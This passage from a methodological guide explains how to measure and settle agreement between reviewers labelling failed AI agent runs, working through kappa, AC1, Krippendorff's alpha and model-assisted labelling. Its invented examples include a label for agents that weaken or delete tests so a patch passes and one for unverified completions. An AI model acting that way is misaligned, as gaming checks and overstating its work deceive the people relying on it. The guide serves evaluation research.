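| Publication | Give results under each reviewer's answers and after adjudication | Adjudicated results with the range that other decisions could have produced, plus both reviewers' answer sheets |

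The two reviewers worked through 41 documents in different random orders, so that any drift in their judgement wouldn't affect the same documents for both. They answered eight questions about each document, choosing "fully reported", "partly reported", "absent" or "not applicable". The main agreement figures cover 29 documents and exclude the pilot documents because the reviewers had discussed them.

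Agreement was low. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close answers, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight questions, with a median of 0.21. The two zeros are for questions where almost every answer was "absent", which makes kappa hard to interpret. For two other questions, agreement was poor even by a measure less sensitive to this problem. The reviewer who relabelled five documents had a kappa of 0.84 with their own earlier answers, so carelessness by that reviewer probably explains little of the disagreement, but the other reviewer's consistency is unknown.

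Many disputes concerned a question about whether an AI system could obtain the answers during a test, for example by searching the web. One reviewer asked whether the question covered only internet access. Angulo and colleagues told both reviewers, in the same words, that it also covered files and other tools. Eighteen disagreements remained, ten of them about whether the question applied. The adjudicator decided that it did in all ten. The researchers have since replaced the explanation with a step-by-step rule, which they haven't yet tested.

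The outsiders' figures are far below the 0.74 to 0.93 that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports for its two authors. The material and questions differed, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage of having written the codebook. But the outsiders did expose rules that the researchers hadn't realised were unclear when they wrote them.

The published range shows how much an adjudicator can affect the results. After adjudication, 39% of documents fully reported separate scores for different groups of test questions. That figure could have been as low as 14% or as high as 51%, depending on how the disputes were settled. The adjudicator knew the study's hypotheses but showed little sign of a consistent preference. In 88 disputes where one answer indicated fuller reporting than the other, the adjudicator chose the higher answer 50 times, the lower 37 times and one in between once.

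Eight pilot documents in the final figures were not relabelled and still have labels based on the older rules. This affected one result. Of the documents on tests where a system could have obtained answers, 5% fully reported their precautions, but that figure comes from a single pilot document and drops to zero when the pilot is excluded.

### Settling disagreements

The team needs one final label for each run in its main results. It has to calculate agreement before choosing those labels, because settling every dispute by discussion would raise agreement to 100%.

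Majority voting inflates agreement less obviously, when each reviewer's labels are compared with the majority's. Suppose three reviewers each choose the right one of two labels 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them will agree on 68% of runs, but each will agree with the majority on 84%, because their own vote helped to decide it. The team should therefore lock the reviewers' original answers and calculate agreement from those, whichever method it uses to settle disputes.

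#### Discussion

Discussion works well when one reviewer has overlooked something. If the first reviewer points to a successful test at step 41 that the second missed, they can settle the disagreement in a minute. Bai and colleagues settled their disagreements by discussion, as did Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who also went back to the original news reports.

When two reviewers discuss a disagreement, the more senior or more stubborn one may win. To reduce this risk, each can reread the run alone before they talk, and they can record which step or rule decided the outcome. If they can't name one, the codebook probably doesn't settle the case, and they should pass it to someone else.

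#### A third reviewer

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, a senior author decided the cases that discussion did not resolve. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, used the same procedure in the review stages that had two reviewers per item. A third reviewer who settles a disagreement should see both labels and the evidence for them, but not which reviewer chose which label.

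A third opinion isn't necessarily correct. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical experts and professional fact-checkers to adjudicate possible errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. When two adjudicators of the same kind judged the same passage, the medical experts disagreed on 22 of 114 passages (19%) and the fact-checkers on 66 of 203 (33%). Most of these passages were already in dispute, like the cases a third reviewer gets. Adjudicators would probably agree more often on ordinary passages.

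Settling only the disagreements also leaves mistakes that both reviewers made uncorrected. Cecil and Freedman sent their adjudicators 389 passages that only a language model had flagged, along with passages on which the original reviewers disagreed. Across all 834 passages, a medical expert saw an error where an original reviewer had seen none about 70% of the time. The researchers had picked passages with some sign of an error, so this isn't the rate at which reviewers miss errors in general. It is still a good reason to give the third reviewer some runs on which the first two agreed, without revealing which they are.

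#### Majority vote

A vote needs at least three reviewers and can still end without a majority. In the part of *SafeTutors* with three reviewers per item, all three chose different labels for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher decided those. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label data, finds that voting often performs well compared with more complex methods. It also lists discarding items without a majority as an option, but a review of failures shouldn't do this because removing the most ambiguous runs would make the categories look clearer than they are.

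A majority label can also hide how much individual reviewers disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled 100 runs by teams of agents without knowing the model or the score. Their agreement on made-up values was only 0.398, measured with a version of kappa for several reviewers. Agreement between a language model and the experts' majority label had a kappa of 0.707. The researchers suggest that voting evened out the experts' different thresholds, which is plausible. The 0.707 is therefore evidence about the model and the combined label, but it doesn't show that any one expert's labels are reliable.

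#### Keeping the disagreement

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of data labelling, objects to forcing agreement at all. It argues that majority votes erase minority views and that teams can raise their agreement scores by removing people who see things differently. This objection is strongest when people's backgrounds affect their answers, as when they judge whether a remark is offensive. It has less force for questions such as whether an agent ran a test, because the trajectory usually shows whether it did. But two careful reviewers may still disagree about which of two errors was decisive, and the final label then hides a real ambiguity.

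A team can choose a final label and still keep the original ones. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, had twelve people label the parts of each argument. They were unanimous on only about 30% of the parts, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. The researchers published the final labels with every individual answer, so readers can tell a narrow majority from a clear one.

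The invented team saves both reviewers' labels and calculates agreement before the reviewers reread and discuss the disputed runs. A developer who has labelled none of the 300 runs then decides any that are still disputed, with ten agreed runs mixed in as a check. For each run that both reviewers labelled, the team publishes the two original labels, the final label and a sentence explaining any change. If the reviewers still consider two labels equally defensible, the team marks the run as ambiguous and calculates its main results once with each label.

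## Calculating agreement between reviewers

The invented team has saved its two reviewers' original labels for the 100 overlap runs and can now measure how well the reviewers agree. Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone because some matches happen by chance. Two people choosing at random between two labels would match on about half of the runs, and with three labels they would match on about a third. A codebook with fewer labels therefore tends to produce higher raw agreement. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* surveys the coefficients that correct for chance. Most of them share one formula and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

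### Kappa from a two-by-two table

For one label, the reviewers' answers fit in a table with four cells. These are the invented team's counts for "unverified completion".

| (Invented) | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| First reviewer: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The reviewers agreed on 24 + 65 = 89 of the 100 runs, so raw agreement, p_o, is 0.89. Chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer had applied the label as often as they actually did, but without looking at the runs. Both would have said yes to 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.087 of the runs and no to 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.497 of them, so p_e = 0.087 + 0.497 = 0.584.

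By luck alone, then, the reviewers would have matched on about 58 runs. That leaves about 42 runs on which they could have done better than luck, and they matched on about 31 more than luck would give. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.89 − 0.584)/(1 − 0.584) = 0.74

Kappa is negative if the reviewers agree less often than chance predicts.

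Kappa does not show which way the reviewers disagreed. Suppose the first reviewer had said yes and the second no in all 11 disagreements. Raw agreement would still be 89% and kappa still 0.74, but the first reviewer would have classified 35% of the runs as unverified completions and the second only 24%. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all 11 would go the same way only about once in a thousand times. A team should therefore always publish the four counts.

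Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from both reviewers' pooled labels. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or its relatives when a small set of items labelled by both reviewers is used to judge the reliability of many items that only one person labelled, as in the invented review. The aim is then to estimate how well any two trained reviewers would agree, so a difference in how often they use a label counts as unreliability. Cohen's kappa treats some of that difference as chance, which raises the result slightly. The choice rarely matters in practice. Both coefficients are 0.74 for the invented table, and they differ by less than 0.01 even in the one-sided version.

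### The interval around kappa

Another 100 runs would have given a somewhat different kappa. A simple approximation of its standard error is:

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n)/(1 − p_e) = √(0.89 × 0.11/100)/0.416 = 0.075

The 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.88. Both reviewers would have to label about 220 runs to narrow it to 0.10 on each side.

This approximation treats chance agreement as known, although the team estimated it from the same 100 runs. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) reprints a longer formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt that accounts for the uncertainty in this estimate. The two formulas give the same interval here, to two decimal places, but their results can differ considerably for rare labels.

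Even the longer formula is unreliable for small samples with one dominant label. Gwet simulated pairs of reviewers classifying items, 95% of which belonged to one category. The formula's variance estimate was close to the real value with 100 items, but with 20 items the real variance was almost five times the estimate, so the formula's confidence intervals would have been less than half as wide as they should be.

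The *bootstrap* doesn't need the formula. As with the failure shares, a computer recalculates kappa for thousands of random resamples. If the overlap contains several runs of the same task, the computer should resample whole tasks rather than individual runs.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) used this method on a very small sample. Calboreanu found 51 inconsistencies in the instruction files of a multi-agent system and graded the severity of each as low, medium or high. Four language models then graded 18 of them from short descriptions, and their most common answer served as the second reviewer's label. The grades matched for 13 of the 18, giving a kappa of 0.46 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.81. This interval is compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement. One more match would have raised kappa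 by about 0.1.

The bootstrap fails when reviewers agree on every case. In Hua's test of a codebook for an automated software pipeline, 26 of the 46 new cases described parts of a system, such as locks or retry limits, and the two model reviewers agreed on the layer for all 26. Every resample of these cases contains only agreements, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if there were no uncertainty.

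Hua therefore also gives a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, of 0.87 to 1.00 for raw agreement. If the true agreement rate were 0.87, all 26 labels would match only about 2.5% of the time. Given how the 26 labels were distributed, that rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.76. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but they came from only two publications. Two of the codebook's five layers had no cases among the 26, so the perfect score provides no evidence about agreement on those labels.

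All these intervals describe how much agreement could vary if the same two people labelled other runs. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) points out that the usual estimates ignore the variation from choosing reviewers. A different pair might agree much less, and a team with only two reviewers cannot estimate how much less.

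### When a label is rare

The invented codebook also has a label for runs in which the agent weakens or deletes a test so that its patch will pass. Each reviewer gave this label to five of the 100 runs.

| (Invented) | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First reviewer: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 94%, higher than for unverified completion, but kappa is only 0.37. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so the reviewers could have exceeded it by at most 0.095, and they exceeded it by 0.035. The longer formula gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.77. If the reviewers had agreed on one more positive run, kappa would have been 0.52.

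Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and some have proposed other coefficients to avoid it. The *prevalence-adjusted kappa* sets chance agreement for a yes-or-no label at one half, however common the label is, so it equals 2p_o − 1, or 0.88 here. Gwet's AC1 is 0.93. But *positive agreement*, which counts only yes labels, is 40%. It equals 2a/(2a + b + c), where *a* is the number of runs that both reviewers marked, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only the first and only the second reviewer marked. Its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 79% because only eight runs were marked.

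These figures all describe the same 100 runs. They differ because they are based on different definitions of chance agreement, not because of a calculation error.

#### The case for each coefficient

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every label as a possible guess. In Gwet's account, reviewers can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and a guess between two labels matches the other reviewer's label half the time. For example, when a trajectory changes no tests, both reviewers can see that, so their agreement is not due to chance.

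Nobody knows how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels. If π is the average share of yes labels, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when half the labels are yes and close to 0 when almost none are. Chance agreement is half the estimate, 2π(1 − π). For the weakened tests, π is 0.05, so Gwet's method gives 0.19 for guessing and 0.095 for chance agreement, far below kappa's chance agreement of 0.905.

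Gwet supports AC1 with the simulation described above, in which the right answer was known. When each reviewer guessed on 5% of items, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the reliability Gwet was trying to measure, while AC1 was within 1%. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is better than kappa for unordered labels. However, Gwet's simulated reviewers chose each label with equal probability when they guessed, which is also the assumption used to derive AC1. A tired reviewer of agent runs is more likely to leave a rare label blank than to choose at random, and two reviewers who both do this will often agree without having checked anything.

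Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low values by arguing that reliability means reviewers can tell the categories apart. If one category covers nearly everything, reviewers can reach high agreement, and even high accuracy, by using it indiscriminately, so the test of reliability is whether they agree on the rare cases.

Their algebra shows that kappa comes close to measuring this directly. Let δ be the share of runs that both reviewers mark with the rare label, and ε the share that each marks alone. If both use the label equally often, then:

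κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

The first fraction is positive agreement, and the second is very small when the label is rare. For the weakened tests, subtracting the second from the first gives 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37.

A more extreme case makes the difference clearer. Suppose each reviewer had again marked five runs, but never the same ones.

| Measure | Chance agreement assumed | Two shared positives (invented) | No shared positives (invented) |
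|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | None | 0.40 | 0.00 |

An AC1 of 0.89 would be misleading for a label that the reviewers never both applied to the same case. Gwet's own example of the paradox is similar. Two reviewers classified 125 people as having or lacking a trait and agreed on 118 (94.4%), but Scott's pi was −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. All 118 agreements were on people judged to have the trait. One reviewer judged that two people lacked it, and the other judged that five different people did. Because they never agreed on who lacked the trait, the negative value is reasonable if that rare group matters.

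A team that creates a label for weakened tests usually wants to find those runs. Kappa and positive agreement are better than AC1 or the prevalence-adjusted kappa for checking whether reviewers agree on which runs those are. AC1 is more relevant if the team wants to know how often the reviewers' answers match across all runs, though raw agreement is simpler and requires no assumptions about how reviewers guess. The choice of statistic matters less for common labels. For unverified completion, for example, kappa is 0.74, the prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.78 and AC1 is 0.81.

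The team should publish the four counts for every label it draws conclusions about, along with raw agreement, kappa with its interval, and positive agreement. The counts show how much the final share depends on settling disagreements, which no coefficient shows. Each reviewer marked 5% of the runs as having weakened tests, but they disagreed about six of the eight runs that either of them marked. Depending on how a third person settles those six, the final share could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

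#### A rare label in practice

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined whether a conversational agent that helped people reflect on their careers followed its instructions, one of which was to ask gently challenging questions. Two people independently labelled 100 of the agent's turns, recording which of nine things each turn did. Kappa for "challenge", in which the agent raises a doubt the person hadn't mentioned, was only 0.34. Because kappa tends to be low for rare labels, the paper also reported the prevalence-adjusted version, which was 0.86.

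A reader can reconstruct the counts from the two kappas. An adjusted kappa of 0.86 means that the reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 turns. For a rare label, a kappa of 0.34 then fits only one table, in which both reviewers marked the same two turns and one marked seven more. Positive agreement was therefore 36%. The reviewer who marked more turns evidently had a much broader idea of what counts as a challenge.

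Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because "advice" was about as rare in the same 100 turns and had a kappa of 0.65. By the same arithmetic, both reviewers marked four turns as advice and disagreed on four others. Nepal and colleagues describe "challenge" as the hardest judgement in their codebook, because the reviewer has to decide whether the doubt came from the agent or the person.

The other weak label was "insight", for turns in which a person draws a conclusion about themselves. Its kappa was 0.54 and its adjusted kappa was 0.76. At that adjusted kappa, the reviewers disagreed on 12 of every 100 turns and agreed that the label applied to only about nine. A reader who saw only the adjusted figures would probably have missed how uncertain both labels were.

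The study's conclusion that the agent rarely challenges people is still fairly safe. It reports challenges in about 1% of the agent's turns, and even the more generous reviewer found them in only 9% of the sample. But this much disagreement between reviewers would have made it unsafe to compare two agents whose rates differed by a few percentage points.

### Codebooks with many labels

For a whole codebook, the table has one row and one column per label. Raw agreement is the share of runs on the diagonal, where both reviewers chose the same label. Chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of runs the first reviewer gave that label multiplied by the share the second reviewer gave it. The formula for kappa stays the same.

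Kappas for codebooks of different sizes are hard to compare, as an earlier study of security repairs shows. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for "silent failures", patches that pass their tests but leave or create a security hole. Two reviewers independently labelled 35 suspicious cases as clear failures, partial failures or false alarms. For each failure, they also labelled whether the agent had omitted a defence, built an inadequate one or introduced a new hole.

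| What the reviewers had to agree on | Cases | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: clear, partial or false alarm | 35 | 80% | 45% | 0.63 |
| Kind of failure | 29 | 76% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Verdict and kind together | 35 | 77% | 20% | 0.71 |

The combined judgement has the highest kappa, and Bai and colleagues use it as their main figure. The reviewers agreed on 28 verdicts and 27 combined judgements, and they couldn't have agreed on more combined judgements than verdicts because each combined judgement includes the verdict. Kappa is still higher for the combined judgement because it has six possible answers instead of three, which lowers chance agreement from 45% to 20%. The intervals also overlap widely, at roughly 0.39 to 0.88 for the verdict and 0.54 to 0.89 for the combined judgement.

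The middle row covers only 29 cases because the researchers left out six that both reviewers had called false alarms. Including them would have raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.73. Because this choice can change the result noticeably, a team should decide which agreements count before calculating anything.

The full table is more informative than any of the three kappas. Five of the seven disagreements in the middle row were about whether the case was a failure at all. The reviewers agreed on the kind of failure in 22 of the 24 cases that both considered failures. Bai and colleagues would probably gain more from a clearer rule for false alarms than from better definitions of the three kinds.

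A team can also calculate agreement for each label by treating all the others as "no", as the invented team did for unverified completion. In the study of silent failures, positive agreement was 88% for clear failures but 60% for partial ones, a difference that the overall kappa of 0.63 does not show.

AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa have another weakness in long codebooks, because they depend on the number of labels available, including labels nobody uses. With *q* labels, chance agreement is 1/q for the adjusted kappa, and for AC1 it is the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by q − 1. If Bai and colleagues had added two verdicts that neither reviewer chose, the adjusted kappa would have risen from 0.70 to 0.75 and AC1 from 0.73 to 0.77, while Cohen's kappa would have stayed at 0.63.

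### More than two reviewers

With three or more reviewers, some runs will have partial agreement. One solution is to calculate kappa for each pair of reviewers and average the results. Artstein and Poesio prefer a single coefficient for the whole group. The most common is Fleiss' kappa, from 1971.

Each run's score is the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If two of three reviewers say yes and one says no, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the run scores 1/3. Raw agreement is the average score over all runs. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all reviewers' labels, squaring each label's share of the total, and adding the results.

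Suppose three reviewers each label 30 runs for unverified completion. All three say yes to 6 runs, two say yes to 4, one says yes to 3, and nobody says yes to 17. The share of reviewer pairs that agree is 1 for each of the 23 unanimous runs and 1/3 for each of the other seven, so raw agreement averages 0.844. Of the 90 labels, 29 are yes, so chance agreement is 0.322² + 0.678² = 0.563. Fleiss' kappa is (0.844 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 0.64.

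Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, so the two kappas can differ slightly for the same pair of reviewers. A team should state which one it used. Fleiss' kappa does not depend on who gave which label, so it also works when the reviewers change from run to run, as in the study of helper agents working in parallel, but every run must have the same number of labels.

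#### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

Krippendorff's alpha covers more designs than any other coefficient here. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels given to the same run, and D_e is the average distance between any two labels in the whole collection. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. Alpha then differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. In the example with three reviewers, alpha is 0.65 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.64.

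Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, because it needs only pairs of labels for the same run. A run with three labels contributes three pairs, a run with two contributes one, and a run with a single label is excluded. Alpha therefore suits a team whose third reviewer had time for only half the sample.

The calculation can't correct for the reason a label is missing. If reviewers skip the runs they find hardest, the remaining runs are easier and agreement looks better than it is. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter on choosing between coefficients, calls missing ratings an important and often overlooked problem. Beesetty's kappa for the native speakers, for instance, left out the answers the new reviewers had called unclear.

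A reviewer who chooses "insufficient evidence" has made a judgement, so the team should treat that as a label, not a missing value. It should publish how many labels are missing and why. It can also recalculate agreement with each missing label counted as a disagreement, to see how much the missing labels affect the result.

### Ordered labels such as severity

Two reviewers who grade a failure's severity as low and high disagree more than two who grade it as low and medium, but Cohen's kappa counts both as complete disagreements. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for grades that are close. Like alpha, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but expected disagreement is calculated from each reviewer's own pattern of grades.

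The team has to decide how much credit to give. In this invented example, two reviewers grade 60 failures.

| (Invented) | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: low | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| First: medium | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| First: high | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The reviewers chose the same grade for 43 of the 60 failures, and ordinary kappa is 0.56. With linear weights, a difference of one grade counts as half a disagreement and a difference of two grades counts as a full one. The 16 one-grade differences and one two-grade difference then add up to 9 disagreements out of 60, or 0.15. Expected disagreement is 0.40, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.40, or 0.63. With quadratic weights, a difference of one grade counts as a quarter of a disagreement, and weighted kappa rises to 0.71.

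The same labels can therefore produce a kappa of 0.56, 0.63 or 0.71, depending on the weights. A team should choose the weights before it sees the labels and publish the unweighted kappa too. Linear weights are a reasonable default for three grades of severity, but they give partial credit when reviewers differ by one grade. That would be wrong if the boundary between medium and high decides whether anyone fixes the problem.

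Calboreanu's severity kappa of 0.46 is unweighted. The paper notes that linear weights would have raised it, but 18 defects would still be too few for a precise figure, which is the larger problem. For ratings from 1 to 5 of how certain people sounded about their plans, Nepal and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.79, with 99% of the paired ratings within one point of each other. The percentage within one point is easy to understand and worth publishing alongside any weighted kappa.

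### Several labels for one run

When reviewers can give a run more than one label, the simplest approach is to make a separate yes-or-no table for each label. Nepal and colleagues did this for the nine things an agent's turn could do, and the study of publicly reported incidents did it for its 12 failure modes. Separate kappas show which labels need work, whereas an average across labels can look acceptable even if one label is nearly useless.

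Under the invented codebook, each run gets one main label and optional secondary labels. The team should calculate one kappa for the main labels and, for each error, another for whether the reviewers recorded it as either a main or a secondary label. Suppose the first reviewer gives a run the main label "unverified completion" and the secondary label "incomplete change", while the second gives it only the main label "incomplete change". They disagree about the main label but agree that the change was incomplete.

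Alpha can also compare whole sets of labels if the team defines a distance between sets. This is often the share of labels that appear in only one of the two sets. In the example, the reviewers used two different labels between them and agreed on one, so the distance is 0.5. Artstein and Poesio warn that the resulting alpha is hard to interpret because several distances are defensible and each gives a different value. Calculating a separate kappa for each label usually gives a clearer result.

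A reviewer who misreads a trajectory may get several of its labels wrong, so labels for the same run are not independent evidence. A bootstrap should therefore resample records rather than individual labels. For this purpose, the study of research agents has a sample of 20 records, however many judgements its reviewers made.

### Agreement on a step number

Reviewers who look for the decisive error also have to choose the step where it occurred, and none of the usual agreement coefficients suits step numbers well. Ordinary kappa treats steps 22 and 23 as entirely different answers, even if the agent wrote a faulty edit at one and saved it at the other. In a run with 50 steps, two people choosing at random would match only 2% of the time, so a correction for chance changes little.

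Alpha can use the squared difference between two numbers as its distance, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. But the results can be misleading, as five invented runs show.

| Run (invented) | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Second reviewer, if always five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 27 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 | 40 | 41 | 45 |

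The reviewers chose the same step in two runs and neighbouring steps in two more. In run 4 their choices were 22 steps apart, perhaps because one traced the failure back to its origin and the other chose the last error the agent failed to repair. Alpha is 0.71, and without run 4 it would be above 0.99. If the second reviewer had always chosen a step five later than the first, alpha would be 0.94, even though they would never have chosen the same step.

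Alpha is high in that last case because expected disagreement is calculated by comparing steps across different runs. The chosen steps range from 2 to 45, so a gap of five looks small. Within a single run, however, five steps can separate a wrong assumption from an unrelated mistake. This method inflates alpha more when the runs vary more in length.

It is better to report both the share of runs in which the reviewers chose the same step and the share in which their choices fell within a small window, such as one step either way. The team should choose this window in advance. In the invented example, the shares are 40% and 80%. The team should then read every run with a larger gap, since a gap like the one in run 4 may reveal an unclear rule in the codebook. A run counts as a disagreement if only one reviewer found a decisive error in it.

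To check whether 80% agreement is better than chance, a computer can repeatedly pick two random steps from each run and count how often they fall within the window that counts as agreement. Picking only from edits and test commands is a stricter test, because reviewers tend to focus on those steps and are therefore more likely to agree by chance than if they chose from the whole run.

### Choosing a coefficient

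A team should choose its coefficient before it calculates any agreement. Otherwise, it could pick the coefficient that gives the result it likes best, since different coefficients can give 0.37, 0.88 and 0.93 for the same rare label.

| Design | Suitable measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one label per run | Cohen's kappa | The full table and agreement for each label |
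| Two reviewers, a rare label | Cohen's kappa and positive agreement | The four counts; AC1 or adjusted kappa only as an addition |
| An overlap that vouches for runs labelled by one person | Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha | How often each reviewer used each label |
| Three or more reviewers, the same number for every run | Fleiss' kappa | The share of unanimous runs |
| Missing labels or varying numbers of reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha | How many labels are missing, and why |
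| Ordered grades, such as severity | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordered distance | The weights and the unweighted kappa |
| Several labels per run | One kappa for each label | The counts for each label |
| A step number | Share of exact matches and share within a set window | The runs with large gaps |

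## Language models and automatic detectors as reviewers

The hypothetical team has labelled 300 of its 2,000 failed runs. At 20 minutes each, the other 1,700 would take one person more than 560 hours. A language model can label them much faster, but the team has to know how far to trust its labels. Models can take four roles in a review, and an agreement figure means something different in each.

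| Role of the model | Who chooses the final label | What the agreement figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting labels | People who have seen the draft | Agreement between people with a shared starting point |
| Second reviewer | A person | Whether one person and the model apply the codebook alike |
| Labelling the whole collection | The model, after a test on human labels | How well the model reproduces people's labels |
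| Replacing people | Models alone | Whether the models are consistent with each other |

### Drafting labels for people to check

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, drafted the labels for *Failure as a Process* and cited evidence for them. The study's kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 therefore measure agreement between people who had read the same draft.

A shared draft can raise agreement even when it is wrong. The invented team's reviewers disagreed about "unverified completion" in 11 of the 100 overlap runs. The answer is either yes or no, so a draft would have matched one reviewer in every disputed run. If the other reviewer had switched to the draft's answer in six of the 11, kappa would have risen from 0.74 to about 0.88 without any improvement in the codebook. A wrong draft can also create a disagreement, but only if just one reviewer accepts it.

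Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly GPT-4's suggestions influenced 410 online workers who were labelling the themes in quotes from community discussions, with five people per quote. Without suggestions, all five workers chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When the workers could see the proposals, the share rose to between 28% and 38%, depending on how the page displayed them. The number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.79 against the labels it had influenced and 0.47 against the unassisted labels. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, though they felt more confident.

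A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the similarity between experts' labels and a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts saw the model's suggestions. But in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), which used simpler software, experts who saw suggestions agreed with experts who didn't as well as two experts without suggestions agreed with each other. In a small check for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding a model's labels from two people lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer.

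None of these experiments used agent trajectories. Reviewers of a run can check whether a test started, so a bad draft may mislead them less than it would someone judging the theme of a quote. But in a long record, they may look closely only at the steps the draft mentions.

One remedy is to hide the model's draft label until reviewers have made their own judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead gives people two conflicting model answers, so that they can't just accept one suggestion. A team that keeps using drafts can have both reviewers label 50 random runs without them and publish the kappa from those runs. Agreement after people have seen the model's label needs a separate name. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) had people reconsider their disagreements with a model after reading its label and reasons, and it warns against treating the result as independent agreement.

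In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed places where each run might have gone wrong, and one of four researchers checked the proposals and chose the decisive step and its cause. Only one person reviewed each run, so they did not measure agreement between reviewers. We therefore don't know how often a second person would have chosen differently, or how often the model's proposals determined the reviewer's choice.

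This also makes it hard to judge the models that Liang and colleagues then tested against those labels. The best setup, which used GPT-5.5, chose the right cause out of six in 55% of runs and the exact step in 45%. Part of the shortfall could come from runs with more than one defensible answer. The two people who labelled developers' sessions for Tang and colleagues agreed on the cause of a problem in only 65% of cases. If people agree about as often on failed searches, 55% is only about ten points below the rate of human agreement.

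### A model as the second reviewer

When a person and a model label the same runs separately, their agreement can expose unclear rules, but it doesn't show that two people would agree. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 review all their records of agent failures. For the type of failure in the GitHub records, kappa was 0.81 between the model and the first human reviewer, compared with 0.65 between two people on a sample of the same records. For failures from research papers, both figures were 0.72.

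The GitHub gap may partly reflect how the first reviewer worked. Some candidate labels came from model suggestions, so the human labels may not have been fully independent of the model's. Li and colleagues report human and model agreement separately and treat the model's as auxiliary. The 0.65 is the relevant figure for another team that wants to know how well people can apply the codebook.

Agreement between people also helps to interpret a model's score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them. One expert labelled 320 answers, and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. For one of the main judgements, kappa was 0.52 between the model and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The model therefore agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did,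 on a distinction that the experts also found hard.

A model can appear to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a model labelled errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems. Kappa was 0.47 between the two people and averaged 0.54 between the model and each person. But the model matched one person much more often than the other, on 91.5% of decisions compared with 84.5%. The people matched each other on 86.8%. The model may simply have shared one reviewer's reading of the codebook.

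### Labelling runs that nobody reads

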